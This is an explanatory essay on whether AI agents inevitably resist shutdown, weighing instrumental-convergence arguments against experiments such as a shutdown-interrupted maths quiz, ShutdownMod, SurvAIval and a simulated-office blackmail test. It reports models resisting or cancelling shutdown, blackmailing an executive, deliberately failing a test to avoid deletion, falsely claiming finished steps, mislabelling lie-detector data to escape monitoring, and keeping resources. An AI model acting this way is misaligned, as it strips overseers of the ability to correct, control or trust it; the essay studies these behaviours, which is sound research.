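Many different goals would lead to the same good behaviour in training, so people have tried counting the goals of each kind to predict which kind a network will learn. *Scheming AIs* discusses the argument that far more goals would lead a model to behave well in order to gain power later than would lead it to behave well sincerely. On this argument, if training results in one of the goals that fit, the model will probably be of the first kind, a schemer.

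Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network has to label 20 pictures as cats or dogs and sees the right labels for 10 of them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label the others, and only one is entirely right. If we go by counting, the network will almost certainly make mistakes, but trained networks often label new pictures very well.

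In a reply, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that a proper count has to weight the solutions, because training favours some over others. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a rule halves its weight. If the correct rule takes 5 bits and each of the 1,023 others takes 20, the correct rule has about 97 per cent of the total weight. A count weighted this way predicts that networks generalise well, and it could still predict scheming if schemers' goals are simple enough.

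That reply defends counting as a method but leaves the argument much weaker, because the answer now depends on which goals training favours, and we can't work that out from the number of goals alone. *Scheming AIs* itself gives more weight to a looser argument, that so many goals would lead to scheming that we shouldn't dismiss the possibility. Belrose and Pope's comparison doesn't refute this looser argument, which gives us a reason for concern but doesn't predict whether scheming will happen.

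Rob Bensinger has argued that a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve something extremely ambitious, such as running a human brain on a computer, would very probably kill everyone if carried out. On this view, the danger comes from the task rather than the agent. Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, replies that reality determines only which plans would work, and the agent chooses among them. Suppose the best dangerous plan has a 90 per cent chance of success and the best safe one 70 per cent. An agent that cares only about success takes the dangerous plan, while one that refuses to harm people takes the safe plan despite its lower chance of success.

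A commenter on Turner's essay uses the example of two gas containers joined by an open door. Almost every arrangement of the particles is close to even, so we can predict that you won't trap 55 per cent of them on one side, whatever sort of person you are. In principle, a device could do it by tracking the particles and working the door to let them through in only one direction, but nobody has one. The commenter claims only that Turner hasn't ruled out that AI is like this. Training is a crude device for sorting goals and plans, and the open question in this disagreement is how well it sorts them. Turner allows that optimising hard for success may by default produce agents that select dangerous plans.

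### Drives copied from human text

Training can also add a drive that serves no further goal. Language models learn from human writing, in which people fear death and fictional computers resist being shut down. A model that has learned to continue such writing may produce self-preserving behaviour when its situation resembles one in those texts.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) discuss earlier tests in which models from across the AI industry sometimes took badly misaligned actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Their company, Anthropic, believes the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic says later versions of its model Claude stopped behaving this way after changes to training, according to *Anthropic Traces Claude's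 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

If Anthropic is right, training both produced the behaviour, through the text the model read, and later removed it. The second claim is better supported than the first, since further training can suppress a behaviour whatever its origin. The origin may also matter less than it seems, because nearly every developer trains on the same internet text, so a drive learned from that text would still be very common.

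Boudry reads the blackmail as role-play, because the scenario was so full of hints, with an affair to exploit and colleagues mourning the model's "death", that a good continuation more or less had to include blackmail. Boudry still advises against giving such a system access to your email and bank account, because it can slip into a role that does the same damage as a real scheme. The role-play reading is therefore only partly reassuring, since an agent that copies itself to another computer because its character would do so is just as hard to switch off.

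In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor names two sources of power-seeking tendencies: persona selection, in which training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate, and reinforcement learning. Tasks alone might instil a drive. For example, if an agent runs thousands of jobs on servers that sometimes crash, setting up an automatic restart always helps, so training strengthens the habit. The agent may then set one up on a server whose owner wants it to stay off, even when doing so serves no plan. Taylor expects misguided power-seeking to become dangerous before the rational kind does, because it doesn't require a workable plan. Taylor therefore recommends more effort on limiting what AI systems can do, as well as on what they want.

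It is unclear how much chance affects which character training brings out. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model 60 times from the same starting point on questions mostly about itself, and let it choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. The request for a reward had one wording in half the runs and another in the rest. The original model always gave its correct name and denied having feelings. The trained versions took on identities ranging from another company's model to the "Guardian Angel of China", and many claimed to be conscious, though some of those said yes to almost any question. Zhong calls it a toy project, and letting a model reward itself removes most of the pressure that ordinary training applies, but the project shows that a model's account of itself can vary widely when only the random seed differs.

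### Why developers may get the drives anyway

People who expect instrumental drives can accept nearly everything above, because their view only requires that the agents companies build resist shutdown, not that every possible agent does. These drives could be common without being inevitable, just as almost every large program has bugs even though nothing about software requires them.

Their first argument is that developers want agents that pursue goals. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses Eric Drexler's model, in which advanced AI instead consists of many services that each do a limited job, but notes that there may be pressures towards agents. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives three reasons to expect such pressures: agents that plan and understand their situation are more useful than systems that don't, the best available training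 methods may produce them, and they may emerge as a by-product of making a system more sophisticated. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, conclude that a superintelligence is very likely to show goal-oriented behaviour.

Persistence is a large part of what makes an agent useful, so developers reward agents for getting past obstacles such as error messages. An agent can come to treat a shutdown as another obstacle. Suppose 200 of 1,000 training tasks contain an obstacle, and in two of those the obstacle is a person telling the agent to stop. A policy of working around every obstacle is right in 998 tasks. Making an exception for people gets the other two right, but this improves the result by only 0.2 per cent, so the pressure to learn the exception is weak. If the grader checks only whether the agent finished the task, the policy without the exception earns more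 reward.

Developers can correct this by including many more requests to stop in training and grading the agent's responses properly. They have a commercial reason to do so, since an agent that ignores its owner is a liability. The same incentive makes AI development resemble domestication, and it has the same weakness, because it only leads developers to correct faults they can see.

The second argument comes from Alec Harris's *Power-seeking agents will likely be developed*. Harris expects models to become more consequentialist, meaning they choose actions for their results, as developers train them with reinforcement learning over longer horizons. A rule such as "copy what a good programmer would type next" works for a short task that resembles earlier ones. Over a month-long project, an agent meets situations that no such rule covers, and if developers grade only the outcome, training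 favours whatever behaviour produces it. Harris expects this shift to give models a motive to seek power, and thinks it will be hard to stop others from building such systems unless the leading labs act first.

This is the defenders' best argument because it explains why a drive that is absent today might appear later, but it isn't conclusive. Selecting an agent for its results within a project doesn't give it goals beyond that project, and a well-informed overseer can use myopic training to teach long tasks without rewarding the outcome. However, companies may find it cheaper to grade results.

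The drive must also be strong enough to matter, and Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence shows that it would be. An agent that usually prefers to stay on, but shuts down when asked, would fit the claim that agents tend to preserve themselves without threatening anyone. Defenders therefore have to show that ordinary commercial training will produce a preference strong enough to override whatever else that training instils.

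### Contingent, or contingent but hard to avoid?

A single system that lacks a drive is enough to show that the drive isn't inevitable, but finding out whether it is hard to avoid requires comparing training methods and their costs. The following figures are invented to show what a developer could look for.

| Stage of training | Long tasks completed | Shutdowns resisted, if the drive is easy to avoid | Shutdowns resisted, if it is hard to avoid |
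|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| After added examples of accepting shutdown | 60% | 0% | 1% |
| After further training on long tasks | 80% | 0% | 15% |

The second stage looks almost the same in both cases, so a developer who stopped there couldn't tell them apart. In the last column, training for ability brings the drive back after other training has removed it. The drive would also be hard to avoid if the second stage eliminated resistance but cut the share of completed tasks from 60 to 40 per cent, because a company under pressure from its rivals might then skip that stage.

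Such a test would need many runs, given how much Zhong's models varied, and shutdowns unlike those in training, because a model could learn to accept familiar ones and resist the rest. It should also vary the reasons for resisting. If resistance disappears when a standby can finish the job, it is probably instrumental, and longer tasks are likely to strengthen it. If it depends on how dramatic the shutdown notice sounds, it probably comes from the training text, and training on different text may be enough to remove it.

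Researchers could also measure the pressure directly, before a drive becomes common. Suppose 30 per cent of an agent's attempts at a task work around a block without asking anyone, and these succeed 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the rest. If training reinforces each kind of attempt in proportion to its successes, the share that doesn't ask rises to 41 per cent after one round and 82 per cent after five. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for this kind of measurement, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research tested it on several models and training set-ups. Arepo, who wants to replace instrumental convergence with something better grounded, could reasonably ask for measurements like these. The defenders could use them equally well,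 because a pressure towards resisting shutdown that appeared under every commercially attractive way of training would be the best evidence yet that the drive is hard to avoid.

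## What do experiments with language models show?

Large language models are the most capable agents available for testing whether instrumental drives are inevitable. They all run on hardware, many can plan and use tools, and researchers can test a dozen of them in the same situation thousands of times. If some resist shutdown and others accept it, the features they share aren't enough to produce resistance.

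A model that accepts shutdown may still have a tendency to stay on. It may have a reason to resist and a stronger reason to comply, like a coffee robot that also has the goal of leaving its user's controls alone. Researchers have to change one feature of the situation at a time to find out why models behave as they do.

### A maths quiz with an interruption

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems and was told partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems.

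Thorstad reports that, with no instruction about how to treat the shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted it in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. Some of the other models almost never did. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when it was told to allow the shutdown even if doing so interfered with the task, and to 2 per cent when the instruction was given priority over all others.

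Surprisingly, models also obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. In the worst case, resistance reached 97 per cent despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the models were confused about priorities. The user had asked them to finish the quiz and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing it. When the DeepMind team told three models that allowing shutdown took priority and explained exactly how to allow it, the models stopped resisting. They still didn't resist when the team added that the model would be wiped and replaced. When the shutdown came only after a model had submitted its answers, all three complied every time.

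A participant in a one-week research sprint run by Bluedot repeated part of this comparison on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with the original instruction to allow shutdown, and in none of 100 with DeepMind's wording, though that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

Schlatter and colleagues can accept most of this, since in their title they attribute the resistance to incomplete tasks and not to a wish to survive. But ambiguity doesn't explain why the models erred toward resisting shutdown. An employee told to finish a report, but to leave if the fire alarm sounds, would rarely disable the alarm. A model that blocks its own shutdown is acting as though staying on helps with its task, which is what the convergence argument predicts. Clearer instructions may work by giving the model a stronger reason to comply, without removing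 its reason to resist.

Whichever account is right, a sentence or two in the prompt can determine whether the same model on the same hardware resists. This is hard to reconcile with a drive that every capable agent must act on. Thorstad adds that the study covers only one task, in which resistance did no significant harm, and that the problem lies largely with one model, Grok 4.

### What each explanation predicts

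Researchers have offered four main explanations for resistance, and more than one could be true of the same model.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Means to a task: a shutdown would leave the work undone | Resistance falls when the work is finished or a substitute can finish it |
| Imitation of human text: the model acts as people or fictional computers would | Resistance depends on the character and the scene, and training on different stories changes it |
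| Habit from reinforcement learning: training rewarded getting past obstacles | Resistance continues when finishing the task serves no purpose, and grows with this kind of training |
| Confusion about instructions | Resistance disappears when the model knows who is asking and which instruction comes first |

Clearer instructions would reduce resistance both in a confused model and in one that understood perfectly and cared about obeying, so a reduction doesn't show which explanation is correct. The most informative experiments change something that would affect resistance under only one explanation.

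### Interrupting ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models resist shutdown because they are confused about who is asking. They took records of AI agents fixing software bugs, doing command-line tasks and working with human developers, and inserted shutdown requests at various points. Seven recent models then continued from those points. Each could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check the request's digital signature.

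The models nearly always stopped. Overall, they failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on bug fixes, 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on the developer sessions. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks. Four of the seven models each complied in all 3,000 of their developer-session tests, but no model complied in every test across all three kinds of work.

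Biyani and colleagues also sent the requests as plain text, with no signature to check. On command-line tasks, Qwen's non-compliance rate was 47.5 per cent without a signature and 11.7 per cent when it could check one. The corresponding rates were 29.1 and 3.9 per cent for Kimi K3, and 23.0 and 0 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5. Much of the apparent resistance therefore seems to come from doubt about who is asking, and an agent that ignores an unverified request may be behaving sensibly.

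In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt doesn't explain all of the resistance. In about a quarter of the responses, the model put the task first. In another 18.5 per cent, it agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than a drive. Kimi K3 was once warned that its budget was nearly exhausted and ordered to stop, and it took the warning as a reason to finish its fix quickly. That could be a habit from training or a misreading.

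The timing of the shutdown requests gives a rough test of whether models resist for the sake of the task. When an agent's work adds value every day, a shutdown loses less value as the deadline approaches. But a bug fix is worth nothing until the agent submits it. Suppose a submitted fix is worth 10 and each remaining step subtracts 1 from that value. Continuing is then worth 2 with eight steps left and 9 with one step left, so an agent that resists for the sake of the fix should resist more towards the end.

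On bug fixes, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent early in the record to 1.2 per cent late in it, and more responses claimed that the work was nearly finished. On command-line tasks, non-compliance peaked around the middle and then fell. Qwen's rate dropped from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, largely because it called fewer requests suspicious. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a time horizon, but none made a model give more weight to the distant future while keeping everything else the same.

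### A robot dog with a red button

Palisade Research, the group behind the maths quiz, also ran an experiment with a physical robot. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model patrolled a room using a robot dog, seeing through its camera and sending it movement commands. A red button in the room would shut the robot down. When the model saw someone press the button, it sometimes interfered with the shutdown, in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it in simulation.

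With only ten physical trials, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the true rate were 52 per cent, ten trials would produce three or fewer cases of resistance about one time in seven. But these results don't suggest that a physical body makes resistance more likely, and some models in the quiz resisted far more often without a robot.

The body also had little to do with the resistance itself. Palisade Research's example is interference with software, which doesn't require a body. The robot dog has a body only in the weak sense, and pressing the button stopped it without damaging it. To find out whether a body matters, researchers would have to give one model the same job with and without a robot, and vary the risk of damage separately from the risk of shutdown.

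### Decisions about the agent itself

The most detailed evidence comes from *SurvAIval*, which a team at Carnegie Mellon University published in November 2026. In each scenario, a simulated person gives an agent a decision about its own future, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand its work over to a replacement, give up computing power or report its own fault. For example, a hospital pharmacy agent must file a safety report about its own dose checks, knowing that the report will lead to its deactivation.

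The agent has software tools for carrying out the decision. A language model rates the agent's behaviour, and fixed rules applied to the tool-use record determine whether the step the person needed took place. There are 46 basic scenarios and 96 variants, each changing one feature of a basic scenario. The team tested 15 models from six developers in 6,944 episodes.

Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of episodes, and in 70 per cent of those the necessary step never happened. Rates ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both made by Google. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61 per cent, while its Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest. The behaviour took four forms, and one episode could include several:

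| Form | Example | Share of self-preserving episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Open objection | Arguing for an option that keeps the agent running | 72% |
| Delay | Putting the step off, or handing the decision back | 61% |
| Covert distortion | Claiming to have done something it hasn't | 36% |
| Intervention | Cancelling the shutdown | 19% |

Some of this behaviour is much more serious than the rest. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person in 43 per cent of its cases, which can be reasonable, and it seldom acted covertly. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 55 per cent of its cases and intervened directly in 46 per cent. Reading the conversation alone can also be misleading, because across all models, agents promised the necessary step but never took it in 35 per cent of self-preserving episodes.

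To find the causes, the team changed one feature at a time in twelve of the scenarios. The figures below are approximate shares of all episodes.

| Change | Agent blocks the step | Agent resists, citing its own fate | Agent resists, citing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| It faces restriction instead of deletion | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| The work gets done without it | 16% | 10% | 6% |
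| The scenario exaggerates the consequences into a disaster | 18% | 9% | 8% |
| A better successor is ready | 19% | 9% | 9% |

In the original scenarios, the fallback had only about a 30 per cent chance of covering the agent's work. If agents blocked the step only to get the work done, a reliable fallback, like a standby for the coffee robot, should have almost eliminated the blocking. A reliable fallback reduced it by a third. Agents cited the task half as often, but they cited their own fate just as often as before. These results support the instrumental explanation, but only for part of the behaviour.

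Replacing deletion with restriction had the opposite effect on the reasons agents gave. They cited their own fate much less often and the task just as often. Exaggerating the consequences made agents less likely to block the step, which counts against the idea that they were acting out a dramatic scene, unless the exaggeration made the scene less believable. The small drop when a better successor was ready could be due to chance.

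An agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so *SurvAIval* also compares scenarios that differ in whether the outcome affects the agent itself. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score changed nothing. When labelling transcripts to train a lie detector, they passed off deceptive ones as honest in 21 per cent of episodes if the detector would monitor the agents themselves, and in 7 per cent if it would monitor another agent or a person.

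Other comparisons show resistance that has little to do with the agent's survival. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of episodes, but in 54 per cent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In another comparison, agents improperly protected an ordinary software tool from a cost cut in 64 per cent of episodes and themselves in 51 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. A researcher who tested only whether agents protected themselves might have mistaken such resistance for a drive to survive.

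Agents resisted most often when the decision was whether to give up access or computing power. They did so in 69 per cent of those episodes, and all 15 models resisted at least sometimes. Their rate of resistance to shutdown ranked near the middle. The closest thing to a universal drive in these experiments was therefore to keep resources, though this finding rests on a small number of scenarios.

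### Survival as a part to play

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models into a grid world based on Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents gather food to stay alive. The prompt explained how agents could die but didn't tell them to survive. In one test, each agent was told to fetch treasure from the north. Nearly all of them complied when the route was safe. When a lethal zone lay in the way, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of trials, while the larger models GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

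The percentages suggest only six trials per model in each condition. The test also can't distinguish an agent that cares about survival from one that expects to fail. According to the prompt, any agent entering the zone would die soon, and even the three models that always complied covered only about half the distance they did on the safe route, which suggests the poison killed them on the way. An agent that turned back may have judged that it couldn't reach the treasure. The agents that went ahead are weak counterexamples to a universal survival instinct, because only a character on a grid died, not the model.

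In another test, two agents with very little energy could share it or kill each other for it. GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, but in only one of six when told it was a player in a simulation game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with either prompt, while GPT-4.1 and both Claude models never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect genuine survival instincts, which they trace to the survival-oriented reasoning in human writing. But one added sentence about a game largely stopped the attacks, so the model may only have been playing a role that the scenario seemed to call for.

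*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models to choose between behaving ethically at the risk of being shut down and causing harm to preserve themselves. Each model gave a public answer and a private "inner thought". GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9 per cent of its public answers and 92.7 per cent of its private ones. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never chose it in private, though it refused to answer about two-thirds of the questions. The study recorded what models said rather than what they did, and asking for a secret thought may encourage a model to invent a sinister one.

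Comparing two versions of Qwen3-30B is more useful. The version trained to reason at length before answering chose the harmful option in 1.3 per cent of its private answers, compared with 41.3 per cent for the version trained to answer directly. The two have the same size and architecture, so the difference must come from their later training. Lu and colleagues also changed how often a model chose the harmful option by adjusting a pattern in its internal activity associated with self-preservation.

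Models sometimes protect one another as well, a behaviour that University of California researchers call peer preservation (Fortune, 2026). The researchers suggest that models may have picked up the human instinct to save loved ones or strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Keeping another model running doesn't obviously help a model with its own task, so this behaviour is better evidence for imitation than for instrumental reasoning.

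### Blackmail, and training against it

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a simulated office, as described in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026). Each model had an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could learn that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of trials.

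*SurvAIval* cites two further findings from this study. The threat of replacement alone produced harmful behaviour, which is hard to explain if models resist only to finish a task. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the samples in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it said the situation was a test.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop a model from blackmailing by training it on stories about AI systems acting well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the training material was unrelated to the test scenario. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

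Both results favour imitation as the explanation. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it predicted an AI in such a story would. Its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools, so it hadn't prepared the model for this situation.

Training the model on examples in which it declined a similar harmful option only partly corrected this, reducing misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent across three such tests. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the model advised a person facing a dilemma worked as well as the best set of such examples, with one twenty-eighth as much text.

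According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. But training can suppress one behaviour without suppressing related ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The later Claude Haiku 5.5 had the second-highest rate in *SurvAIval*, though mostly for objecting and delaying.

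The team also doubts that rewards in training taught the model to blackmail. When they repeated a small version of the later training on another model, its misbehaviour fell slightly. However, that version concentrated on safety data, and when they checked whether the improvements survived further reinforcement learning, they again used environments aimed at harmlessness. Neither experiment shows what would happen after extensive training on long, difficult tasks, where a habit of working around obstacles would be most likely to form.

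### What differences between models imply

The models in *SurvAIval* faced the same scenarios with the same tools, and the highest rate of self-preservation among them was sixteen times the lowest. All of them run on hardware and can carry out multi-step tasks, so these features can't explain the difference, which must come from how developers built and trained the models. This is strong evidence against the claim that any capable agent with a body in the weak sense will reliably resist shutdown.

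No model in *SurvAIval* had a rate of zero, but occasional failures to stop, in scenarios designed to provoke them, don't establish a drive in every model or show that one is inevitable. The benchmark counts self-preserving behaviour whatever its cause, and some of it comes from limited ability, such as ending a conversation too early. The two language models that rated the episodes also disagreed about roughly 4 per cent of them, which is as large as Gemini 4 Argon's rate.

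We can't predict from these results what stronger models will do, because ability doesn't have a consistent effect even among present models. The most capable models resisted most in the maths quiz, but the larger ones were more obedient in the grid world. Greater ability could make a model better both at understanding what its user wants and at finding ways to avoid shutdown.

A model may also comply only because it would probably fail if it resisted. As it grew stronger, it might start resisting once it was likely enough to succeed, even if its goals hadn't changed. A test run while it was weak wouldn't reveal that it might resist later.

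Stronger models may also be better at recognising tests. Kimi K3's reasoning described the situation as a probable test in 95 per cent of the *SurvAIval* episodes where the team had a record of its reasoning. It still showed self-preservation in 29 per cent of them, so recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour. But a model disposed to keep itself running could use that ability to behave well until the test was over. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't yet know whether their training methods will keep working as models improve, and that their audits can't yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic actions on its own.

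Anyone who claims that all sufficiently capable agents resist shutdown can dismiss any model that allows it as not yet capable enough. The claim is testable only if they specify in advance how capable a model must be, and accept that a model which reaches that level and still reliably allows shutdown would prove them wrong.
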